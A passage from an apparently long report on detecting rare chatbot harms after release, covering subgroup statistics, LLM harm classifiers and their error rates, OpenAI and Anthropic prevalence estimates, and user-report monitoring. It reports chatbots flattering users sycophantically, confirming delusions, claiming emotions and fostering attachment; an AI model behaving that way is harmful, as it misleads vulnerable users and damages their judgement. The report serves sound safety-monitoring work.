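How the company chooses among groups that appear harmed also affects whom it identifies. León and Anderson simulated trials of 500 to 1,500 patients in which 12.4% or 31% belonged to a harmed group. The largest group that passed their tests was about three times the size of the truly harmed group, while the group with the largest estimated harm was 0.61 to 0.77 times that size. Choosing the largest group whose estimated harm was within 20% of the maximum came closest, at 1.12 to 1.19 times the true size.

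### Partial pooling

Another way to restrain extreme estimates is partial pooling, which combines each group's own data with what the company knows about all groups. Suppose the overall harm rate is 0.1% and the company gives this knowledge the same weight as data from 1,000 users. That is equivalent to starting every group with one case among 1,000 users. If two of a group's 100 members are harmed, the estimate is

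(1 + 2)/(1,000 + 100) = 0.27%,

instead of the raw rate of 2%. If the group had 10,000 members and 200 cases, the estimate would be 1.8%, because the group's own data would greatly outweigh the starting assumption.

Pooling keeps the company from reacting to noise in small groups, but it can also hide a group whose rate really is different. If the true rate in the group of 100 is 2%, the company should expect two cases, and the pooled estimate is about seven times too low. Bi and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which too much pooling biases the estimates and too little makes them unstable. They also caution that choosing the amount of pooling to make predictions accurate on average can conceal errors in a small group.

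A company often decides how much weight to give the starting assumption by looking at how much the rates vary between groups. If an update badly harms one small group but doesn't affect the other 99, the rates will hardly vary, so the company will pool heavily, which makes the harmed group harder to spot.

A different starting assumption can allow for a group with an unusually high harm rate. Suppose the company assumes that each group has a 99% chance of a 0.1% harm rate and a 1% chance of a 2% rate. The expected overall rate is almost the same as before. But after two cases among 100 members, the probability that the group has the 2% rate rises from 1% to 38%, and its estimated rate is 0.8% instead of 0.27%. For a serious harm, a 38% chance would be reason enough to read the group's conversations immediately. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% and 2%, and two cases provide little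 evidence about whether those figures are right.

### Traits that no recorded feature reveals

All of these methods can find a harmed group only if the recorded features at least partly identify its members. CLASH, for instance, estimates the average effect on people with the same features. If users recovering from an eating disorder look just like everyone else in the records, the harm to them will be equally diluted in every group the company can construct, however many users the company has.

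Usually some feature partly indicates who belongs to the subgroup. Suppose people in recovery make up 1% of users, and half of them are among the 5% of users who often ask about food. Then one in ten frequent askers is in recovery. Let N again be the number of subgroup members the company would need in each arm if it had a list of them. With the list, it would have to enrol about 100N users in each arm. Without it, the company would need about 2,000N if it compared only the frequent askers and 10,000N if it compared everybody. Comparing only the frequent askers therefore reduces the number of users needed by four-fifths, but that number is still 20 times what it would be with a list.

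Adam and colleagues tested CLASH with imperfect features, using cases where only half or three-quarters of the people in a recognisable 25% minority were harmed. CLASH still stopped more often than the test on everyone. But a feature is far more informative when half of the people who have it are harmed than when only a tenth are.

The company could also let software sort users into clusters according to what they write. Bi and colleagues point out that a clustering program will divide even a uniform population, and that testing the clusters on the data that produced them inflates false alarms. In an experiment, the company should also form the clusters from conversations held before the update. If a warmer chatbot prompts people to talk more about their feelings, a cluster of emotional conversations held after the update would contain different sorts of people in the two arms, and the comparison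 would no longer be between randomized groups.

A company could look for these subgroups by recording more about its users, for example by asking about their medical history or having a language model infer it from their conversations. This would create sensitive records, such as a list of people with eating disorders, which could harm those people if it leaked or if the company later used it for advertising. The model would also mislabel some people, who might never learn that they had been labelled. Removing names gives little protection when a group has only three members.

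Recording more facts about users can also make harm harder to detect. Each additional yes-or-no fact triples the number of possible groups. With a Bonferroni correction for every possible group, a bet on a tripled rate then needs one more case to signal harm. A new fact is therefore worth recording only if it separates harmed users from the rest well enough to make up for that extra case. A company could ask volunteers to disclose a few sensitive traits and delete the answers at the end of the stage. This would limit the damage from a leak, but the people most at risk may be the least willing to answer.

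## Recognising harm in conversations

Most of the calculations so far assume that the company knows which conversations were harmful. But it cannot read every conversation, so it relies on software that makes mistakes. When a harm is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the real cases, and they can be more common in one subgroup than in another.

### From conversations to counts

A monitor starts with a sample of conversations. A harm classifier, often a language model with written instructions, labels each one as harmful or harmless. Human reviewers check some of the labels, and the monitor uses their findings to estimate how many conversations fit the company's definition of harm.

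*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest, an image-sharing site, that estimates every day what share of views went to posts that break a given rule. Before launching a new measurement, Pinterest compares the language model's labels with the majority vote of three human labels. Labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone and takes about a fifteenth of the time.

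Two probabilities describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity, r, is the probability that it flags a harmful conversation. Specificity is the probability that it leaves a harmless one unflagged, and the false-positive rate, f, is one minus the specificity. If a share θ of conversations is harmful, the classifier flags a share rθ + f(1 − θ) of all conversations, and the share of its flags that are correct is

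rθ / [rθ + f(1 − θ)].

Measuring r and f requires a trusted set of human labels, which can be hard to get. Even the clinicians OpenAI consulted often disagreed with one another, so a classifier label that differs from one reviewer's is not necessarily wrong.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 0.1% of the warmer chatbot's conversations are harmful, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Suppose also that its specificity is only 98% for people who write in a certain dialect, perhaps because it misclassifies their slang as distress. The table shows the classifier's results for 100,000 conversations from each group.

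| | Most users | Dialect group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless but flagged | 999 | 1,998 |
| All flags | 1,089 | 2,088 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.3% | 4.3% |

The dialect group's flag rate is nearly twice as high, although harm is equally common in both groups. A search for unnamed subgroups could single these users out, and more data would make the mistaken finding look more certain. An age group whose ordinary way of writing confuses the classifier would have the same problem.

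Role-play may cause errors like these. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to detect replies in which a chatbot claims to have a body. It flagged 26.7% of replies in a collection of conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. About 77% of the flagged replies contained actions written between asterisks, as in role-play, compared with 25% of the others. The researchers could not tell whether the flagged replies were real claims or fiction.

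Comparing people with and without the update within the dialect group removes the spurious difference, provided the classifier misreads the dialect equally often in both arms. But the update may change how often the classifier errs. If warmer replies raise the false-positive rate among most users from 1% to 1.1%, the classifier will flag 1,189 of 100,000 conversations instead of 1,089. If the update instead doubles the true harm, the classifier will flag 1,178. The company therefore cannot tell from the number of flags whether harm has doubled or only the tone has changed.

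False flags also add noise when the error rates stay constant. With a perfect classifier and independent conversations, the company would need about 18,500 conversations in each arm to have 80% power to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. With this classifier it would need about 175,000. If reviewers read every flagged conversation and judge it correctly, the number falls to about 20,600, with only about 470 flags to read across both arms. The reviewers should not know which version of the chatbot produced each conversation. The comparison also requires the classifier to be equally sensitive to harm in both versions, and the company cannot check this from the flags alone.

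### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows r and f, it can solve the formula for the flag rate to find the true share of harmful conversations:

θ = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

For most users this gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. For the dialect group it also gives 0.1% if the company uses that group's own false-positive rate of 2%. If the company uses the general rate of 1% instead, it gets 1.2%, twelve times the true rate.

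It therefore needs human labels from the subgroup itself. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how errors in the estimates of r and f affect the result. When the classifier has labelled a very large number of conversations, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[(1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations with human labels. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny, so ten harmful conversations are enough to estimate sensitivity for this purpose. The harmless ones are the expensive part. To reduce the standard error to 0.05 percentage points, which is still half the true rate, reviewers must label about 50,000 of them, or about 100,000 in the dialect group.

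If reviewers read 50,000 randomly chosen conversations and simply counted the harmful ones, the standard error would be about 0.014 percentage points. For a harm this rare, the correction is worthwhile only if the company can reuse the labels for many later estimates. Reusing them after an update is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators not to use one set of error rates for several models without justifying it. The old chatbot and the warmer one are different models, and the change in tone is a reason to measure the error rates separately for each.

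### Reviewing flagged and unflagged conversations

A company can avoid relying on old error rates by having people review random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations from the current release. If the classifier flags a share F of conversations, and reviewers find that a share a of the flagged sample and a share b of the unflagged sample are harmful, the estimated prevalence is

Fa + (1 − F)b.

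Reviewing the flagged conversations takes little work, since about one in 12 is harmful. But only ten of the 98,911 unflagged conversations are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 10,000 to find one. If they read 1,000 and find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that are harmful. The classifier could then have missed nearly 300 harmful conversations while catching 90, so its sensitivity could be as low as 23%.

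*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used software to look for violations in the transcripts of tests on AI agents. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, but they still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

The company can also use a risk score to oversample likely cases, then reweight the results. If pⱼ is the probability of drawing conversation j, and yⱼ is 1 if reviewers judge it harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

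Σ(yⱼ/pⱼ) / Σ(1/pⱼ),

summed over the reviewed conversations. Pinterest draws posts roughly in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. The score affects only which posts enter the sample, so a poor one makes the estimate less precise but does not systematically distort it, as long as every post has some chance of selection.

Reweighting gives a few reviewed conversations a lot of influence over the estimate. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations out of 100,000. Each flagged conversation then counts as about one, and each unflagged conversation counts as 99. One harmful conversation in the unflagged sample would therefore add 99 cases to an estimate of about 90. When an alert fires, Pinterest sends the most influential cases to specialists before accepting the change as real.

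Dobi and colleagues use a single daily sample to produce estimates for many segments, such as countries, but this works less well for a small subgroup. If the dialect group accounts for 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations, the sample will include only about ten of the group's unflagged conversations. The company could instead have reviewers read all 1,000, which would take 50 hours at three minutes each and make both the classifier and the weights unnecessary. But those 1,000 would contain only one harmful conversation on average, so the company could not estimate the group's underlying rate precisely even from a perfect count.

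### What OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that around 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For a service with 800 million weekly users, these shares would amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some people in both groups.

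OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, and warned that its estimates could change materially. It did not publish error rates with the estimates. If its system wrongly flagged just 0.035% of users, half of the 0.07% of users it flagged would be false positives.

Both figures measure users' states, not harm caused by ChatGPT. OpenAI separately estimated that, in both areas, an update to GPT-5 had led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. This measures the model's behaviour, but OpenAI did not publish how common these responses were in ordinary use before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how many remained.

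In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for interactions with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe".

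Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared at a severe level in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

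Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to find such cases, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

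To validate Claude Opus 4.5's ratings, one person scored 50 conversations on seven scales. The model matched the person exactly on 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level on 96%. The conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, and the researchers oversampled severe cases. In a separate check on 5,000 such conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

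This validation shows that the larger model could broadly apply the scales, but 50 conversations are too few to establish the very low false-positive rate that the estimates require. If the model wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severely distorting beliefs, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the 1,140 or so total cases implied by the 0.076% estimate. The published confidence intervals are narrow because they reflect the size of the sample but not the classifier's errors. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

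The researchers think the figures for beliefs and actions that had actually changed are probably lower bounds, because many users never return to say what happened. This is plausible, but it holds only if the classifier missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, and the researchers had only a handful of known cases for checking the classifier. Other researchers may be able to test such estimates. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude use with the company's privacy-preserving analysis tool.

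### Harm that builds over weeks

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user came back every night with the same fear. Chu, Wu and colleagues studied repeated use in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026). In the longitudinal part of their data, 110 people talked weekly for four weeks with a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 that remembered earlier sessions, producing 386 transcripts. A language model sorted users' messages into five categories, including distress and requests for help, and the chatbot's replies into seven, including advice and follow-up questions. The researchers then estimated how likely the chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

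Over four weeks, the chatbot became less likely to ask a follow-up question when users expressed distress. The probability fell by about 8 percentage points a week for internal distress and by 6.5 points a week for distress caused by outside events. When the distress was internal, the chatbot increasingly set boundaries or referred users elsewhere. The mix of user messages hardly changed over this period, and labels from a second language model showed the same trend.

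Two of the researchers independently coded 300 exchanges to check the classifier's labels. The classifier found 80% of follow-up questions, and 80% of its labels for them were correct, which supports the main result. It found only about a third of boundaries, pushback and referrals, although around nine in ten of its labels for these were correct, so their true number was probably about three times the measured one.

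The study also compared users by psychological profile. Those who had scored high for depression, anxiety and loneliness beforehand received fewer follow-up questions about outside sources of distress, by 27 percentage points. Chu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. They tested 518 comparisons, and this one was not significant after their strictest correction for multiple testing.

Akpinar and colleagues propose a measure that a company could apply to every reply and add up over time. Their software looks for eight risky behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human company, or promising always to agree with the user. A lightweight classifier selects suspicious replies, and the system flags those that a language model confirms. On held-out replies labelled by humans, 86% of flags were correct on average, and the system found 76% of the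 behaviours. The researchers had chosen these replies to include many examples of the behaviours, so a smaller share of flags would probably be correct in ordinary traffic.

When applied to 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, the system flagged 1.5%, while the language model alone flagged 0.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile, since the combined system is supposed to flag a reply only when the language model agrees. On the same data, the first stage reduced calls to the language model by 97%, which would make daily monitoring much cheaper.

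In 705 conversations from a study of delusions linked to chatbots, the behaviours flagged by a classifier tended to persist. After a reply in which the chatbot claimed to have emotions, the next reply was 3.6 times as likely as an average reply to do so again. For replies that encouraged attachment, the ratio was 7.3. This could mean that one risky reply leads to another, but the same clustering would appear if some conversations were risky throughout and others never were, or if the classifier kept misreading one chatbot's style. To tell these explanations apart, a monitor would have to check whether the rate rises within individual conversations and have people review whole sequences of replies.

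### Whether a risky pattern predicts injury

Neither Chu and colleagues nor Akpinar and colleagues tested whether the behaviour they measured predicts injury. If a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions asks fewer questions, it may be because it already has the answers, or it may be failing to help people who need it. Akpinar and colleagues say that their flags are not evidence of harm to any individual, and that researchers will have to follow users over time to find out which patterns predict bad outcomes.

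To find out, researchers could measure the pattern during a user's first weeks and assess the user's health later, without relying on the same chats. Suppose a serious injury occurs in 0.1% of users without the pattern and 0.2% of those with it. The study would need about 18,500 people in each group for 80% power. If only 1% of users show the pattern, the company would have to monitor about 1.85 million people to find enough who do, nearly twice as many as use the warmer chatbot.

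Even if the pattern predicted injury, it might not cause it. Sharma and colleagues found that severely vulnerable users had more conversations with disempowerment potential, and such users may be more likely to come to harm whatever the chatbot does. The pattern could still help a company decide whom to offer support. To learn whether removing it would prevent injuries, the company would have to randomly assign users to versions with more or less of the pattern and compare how often they are injured. The company can correct replies that confirm delusions without waiting for that result, because such replies are wrong whether or not anyone is injured. When the behaviour is ambiguous, such as asking fewer questions, the company has less reason to act and would need evidence about users' lives outside the chat.

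## Learning from users' reports

Some users will press a feedback button, email the company, post on Reddit or talk to a journalist to report what happened to them after a chat ended. These reports may describe harms that nobody had thought to measure, but they come only from people who choose to make them.

### What a list of reports leaves out

Suppose the company with the warmer chatbot receives 40 reports from people who say it encouraged them to fast. The company cannot calculate a harm rate from these reports alone, because they don't show how many people asked about dieting or how many were harmed but didn't report it. There could be 40 harmed users if all of them sent reports, or 4,000 if only one in 100 did. Some of the 40 may also be wrongly blaming the chatbot.

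A rising number of reports is just as hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. When a release grows from 20% of users to 50%, the company should expect two and a half times as many reports even if the update is no more harmful than before.

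### Comparing shares of reports with shares of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that divides a group's share of the reports by its share of the users. If Portuguese speakers are 4% of users but send 8% of the reports, the ratio is 2. The monitor chooses a limit, β, and tests whether the ratio exceeds it, without needing to know how many users were harmed or what share of them report. Each new report either comes from the group or does not, so the monitor can run a separate betting test for every group, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups.

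A high ratio could mean that the group suffers more harm, or only that it complains more. To separate the two, let ρ be the number of reports divided by the number of harmed users, and let ρ_G be the same figure within group G. The share of all users who report is ρ times the overall harm rate, and the share of the group's members who report is ρ_G times the group's harm rate. Dividing the second by the first gives

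share of reports / share of users = (ρ_G / ρ) × relative risk,

where the relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the overall rate. If the left side is at least β, and ρ_G is at most b times ρ, the relative risk must be at least β/b. With a β of 1.75 and a b of 1.25, it is at least 1.4, so members of the group come to harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

The monitor has to assume a value for b, because the reports are not enough to estimate it. A ratio of 1.75 could come from a group that suffers 75% more harm and reports it at the usual rate, or from one that suffers no extra harm but reports harm at 1.75 times the usual rate.

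The assumption also protects only against false alarms, so the test can still miss real harms. If people recovering from an eating disorder come to harm three times as often as other users but report it half as often, their ratio is about 1.5, which is below the test's threshold of 1.75. A harm that affects every group equally doesn't change each group's share of reports, so the test would probably have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which drew complaints from many kinds of users. A monitor would have to detect that kind of harm from the total number of reports.

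### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a US database that takes reports from patients, health workers and manufacturers. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex and set α at 10% across all of them. A gambler betting on any one group therefore had to turn $1 into $290 to raise an alarm.

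The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, with β set at 2, and after 80 reports, on 5 April, with β set at 3. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. The speed did not depend on a lucky order of reports, since the test flagged a group within 100 reports in about 80 of the 100 runs in which the researchers shuffled the order.

The researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for. They suggest that the case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have pointed a monitor to myocarditis. Without that hint, the monitor might have had to test 1,000 possible side effects, which would raise the threshold from $290 to $290,000 but require only about 2.2 times as many reports. A chatbot company would find it harder to include the right outcome on its list, because chatbot harms have no standard catalogue like the one doctors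 use for diseases.

The researchers also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine, because the government data gave separate totals for age and for sex. They multiplied the two shares. For example, if 20% of vaccinated people were aged 18 to 29 and 45% were male, the estimate for men in that age group would be 9%. This is correct only if men make up the same proportion of every age group. However, the flag at a β of 3 suggests that a moderate error would not have changed the finding. If the true share had been 1.5 times the estimate, the ratio would still have been above 2.

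The test is less clear evidence against the vaccine because it compares young men with other vaccinated people, not with unvaccinated young men. If young men get myocarditis more often than others anyway, a harmless vaccine could produce the same flag. To rule this out, a monitor would need a background rate for each group or a control group.

### Simulated complaints about mortgages

In a second study, Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints could have revealed unequal treatment by mortgage lenders. They used 2019 records of about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest US lenders. They counted applicants as harmed if they were refused a loan despite having a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The records show who was refused, so the researchers could calculate each group's true relative risk, but they had to simulate who would complain.

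The experiment covered three patterns of complaint. In the first, refused applicants with healthy finances complained 90% of the time, and those who were struggling financially 10%. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. The third swapped the first pattern's rates, so most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm being tested for. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed, on average, before it flagged any of 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

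| β | Healthy finances, more complaints | Everyone refused complains | Poor finances, more complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

A small increase in β can multiply the waiting time, because evidence builds up slowly when a group's ratio is only just above the limit. In one of the 100 runs used for the largest figure, the test had not flagged any group after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method permits without a further correction.

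The least informative complaints produced the fastest alarms, so a fast alarm doesn't mean the data are good. Still, the groups that the betting test flagged first had an average true relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98, well above the 1.2 that the researchers set out to detect.

A faster test did worse at identifying harmed groups. It approximates the chance variation in each group's share of reports, and its false-alarm guarantee holds only as the number of reports grows large. With a β of 1.6 and complaints mostly from people with poor finances, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, about a sixth as many as the betting test needed. But the groups it flagged had an average true relative risk of only 1.05, so in some runs it must have flagged a group whose risk was barely above average or not above average at all.

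The assumption about reporting was badly wrong. A β of 1.6 guarantees a relative risk of 1.2 only if no group's ratio of reports to harm exceeds 1.33 times the average, and in the simulation one group reached 2.7 times. The wrong assumption cannot fully explain the failure, because the betting test was run on the same kind of complaints and flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.71. The fast test also did better at the neighbouring values of β, where the groups it flagged had average relative risks of 1.47 and 1.58. A company that used the fast test would save time but need to investigate each flag before acting on it.

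### Trying the method on a chatbot

The mortgage simulations used thousands of complaints, but a rare harm may produce only a handful. Suppose people recovering from an eating disorder are 1% of the warmer chatbot's users but send 10% of the reports about dieting advice. The company sets β at 1.75 and bets that the group's true share of reports is 10%. Each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 5.7, and each report from anyone else shrinks it by 8%. On average, the money reaches $20 after about 31 reports. If the company is testing 100 groups, the money has to reach $2,000, which takes about 80 reports on average. If one harmed user in 20 sends a report, more than 600 people have already been harmed by the 31st report. An update that harmed 100 people would generate only about five reports.

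Some users will never report a harm because they do not recognise it. A person whose delusion the chatbot has confirmed may think that only the chatbot understands them and, as Anthropic's ratings data suggested, may give the conversation a thumbs-up. Relatives and friends may notice the harm when the user does not, so a report form should be open to them too.

Publicity changes who reports. If a newspaper runs a story about chatbots and eating disorders, people in recovery may become three times as likely to report a bad answer. Their share of reports would nearly triple even if the chatbot had not changed, and a b of 1.25 would be far too low. A company could analyse reports from before and after the story separately, but it may never learn about a post in a private group that has the same effect.

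People can also coordinate their reports. The betting test treats each report as an independent draw, so a few consecutive reports from one small group can raise the alarm. In the example, two consecutive reports from people in recovery would be enough if the company was testing only that group. Five would be enough if it was testing 100 groups, so one person with five accounts could pause the release. The company can reduce this risk by checking that each report refers to a real conversation and by requiring a minimum number of reports before it acts.

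A report form can ask whether someone is recovering from an eating disorder, but the company may not know what share of all its users are in recovery. If it assumes 1% and the true share is 2%, the ratio of the group's actual reports to its expected reports will be about 2, even if the group suffers no extra harm and is no more likely than others to file a report. The test will eventually raise a false alarm, however small the company makes α.

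A staged rollout can avoid several of these problems because the company knows which version each reporter used. If it randomly assigns equal numbers of users to the update and the control group, it can compare how many reports come from people in recovery in each. It does not need to know what share of users are in recovery or how often they report problems, as long as the update does not change people's willingness to report. If 11 of 12 such reports come from users with the update, the bet on a tripled rate reaches $43, which is enough for an alarm when the company is testing one group. This comparison can also detect a harm that affects all groups equally. But people may be less inclined to complain about a warmer chatbot, and the comparison ends when everyone has the update.

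### A system built for reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that AI systems need a permanent channel through which anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and some findings would lead to action, such as returning to the previous model. The researchers know of no public reporting system like this in mainstream use for AI.

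The researchers argue that combining the reports matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. As far as the researchers know, the complaints have not led to further enforcement or legislation, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. Vaccine monitors, by contrast, look for side effects that appear in their database unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

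The GPT-4o episode shows what can happen without a formal system. Users posted examples of the flattery, and likes and reposts brought the most striking ones to OpenAI's attention. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing delusions that had developed over weeks of conversation, but those accounts didn't lead to as quick a response. The proposal suggests that individual stories on Reddit were less persuasive than many posts on Twitter. But it also notes that the delusions were harder to fix, since OpenAI could remove the flattery by restoring an older model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that combining reports helps, though it illustrates that a harm to a small group may never produce a popular post.

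Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gathered better evidence by asking volunteers to report recommended YouTube videos they regretted watching. Its study found that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

Who runs the reporting system affects both the data available and the response to reports. A company can match reports with its logs and withdraw an update the same day, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them to itself. An outside body is more independent, but it doesn't know each group's share of users, which the statistical test requires, and it may run out of money. Dai and colleagues also warn of low participation and of "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile reviews. Nobody knows what proportion of harmed chatbot users would use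 such a system. A survey could estimate this for common problems, but would find too few people affected by a rare one.

### Posts on social media

Reddit already contains millions of unprompted comments on AI. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 that described harms or worries linked to AI. The model then derived 12 categories and 47 narrower ones from the posts.

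One of the narrower categories was grief over the loss of an AI companion, which was missing from all the expert lists of AI harms that the researchers reviewed. It contained about 8,500 posts, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. The effect of such changes was visible within days. Users' reports have an advantage over a search of recorded features because users can name a harm or a group that the company had not considered.

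The counts are much less reliable. The researchers checked 50 posts the filter had kept and 50 it had rejected, and reported that 70% of the kept posts were relevant and that the filter's sensitivity was 97%. But that sensitivity applies to a sample with equal numbers of kept and rejected posts, whereas the full collection has about nine rejected posts for every one kept. The reported figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. At that rate, the filter would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts in the full collection, and its sensitivity would be nearer 80%, though a single error is too few to estimate the rate well.

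The researchers' choice of forums may exaggerate the growth in complaints. They selected the 1,000 forums with the highest proportion of AI-harm posts in May and June 2026, then collected earlier posts from the same forums. A forum with many complaints in early 2025 but few by May 2026 would probably be left out. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They also don't know how many people used each chatbot, so they cannot calculate a rate of harm from the posts.

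Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) followed one forum for longer in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, using 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about seeking mental health support from ChatGPT, or becoming attached to it, began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers then applied a monitoring method designed for live data and found that it could have detected the increase by October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. However, they developed the method after the problem was well known.

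Someone monitoring the system could reasonably treat the increase in emotional posts as a reason to examine those conversations, but not as an estimate of how many people were in trouble, since many people may benefit from talking about their feelings. The increase also doesn't measure how often people use ChatGPT this way. People post about what seems new or moves them strongly, so the number of posts on a subject can fall while people use ChatGPT for it more. Posts about programming became less frequent over the same three years, which the researchers think may be because programming with ChatGPT had become routine.

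### Counting incidents in the news

News reports usually describe an injury, so they are more direct evidence of harm than logs or complaints about tone. But journalists cover few cases, and several articles may describe the same one. Mengesha and colleagues tried to use two databases of news stories to estimate how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users in 2024 and 2025.

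In the AI Incident Database, the researchers' software found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of these came from two entries that did not describe individual cases, one about OpenAI's statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 described individual cases. In a second database, run by the OECD, matches rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

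They then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and the researchers assumed the same rate for US users of every chatbot. They multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the proportion of unsatisfactory replies, which they took to be 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. By this estimate, 2.4 million of the 4 million conversations in 2024 had unsatisfactory replies, as did 4 million of the 12 million in 2025. Because the proportion fell, the researchers concluded that each conversation had probably become safer.

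Separating exposure from harm in this way avoids mistaking growth in use for growth in danger. But the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's failure rates, so the apparent improvement comes from the company's own evaluation, applied to all its competitors as well. The news stories had almost no influence on the result. OpenAI also measured those failure rates on conversations it described as challenging, so they may be too high for ordinary ones.

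Medical records could provide a more independent count. Reiter notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that voluntary incident databases have very uneven coverage, partly because most people do not know they exist. He prefers a Danish study of psychiatric notes from a population of 1.5 million. It found 38 cases, fewer than 0.1% of the psychiatric service's patients, in which chatbot use had done harm, for example by strengthening a delusion. The researchers knew how many patients the service had, a total that no news database can provide. But a case appears in the notes only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and the clinician wrote it down, and calculating a rate of harm among users would also require knowing how many patients used one.

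## Using evidence from before release

Users can report a harm only after it has happened to someone. Before release, a company can try the new model on test questions, past conversations and simulated users, where a bad answer harms nobody. It can also run far more tests than there will be conversations in the first stage of the release. These tests can partly make up for a small first stage, but only for the kinds of conversation they include.

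### Forecasting from a few queries to many

Suppose the company asks the warmer chatbot 1,000 questions about dieting, gets no dangerous answers, and expects 100,000 such questions after release. A question that drew a safe answer once may still have a small chance of drawing a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues use these small chances to forecast what will happen at the larger scale.

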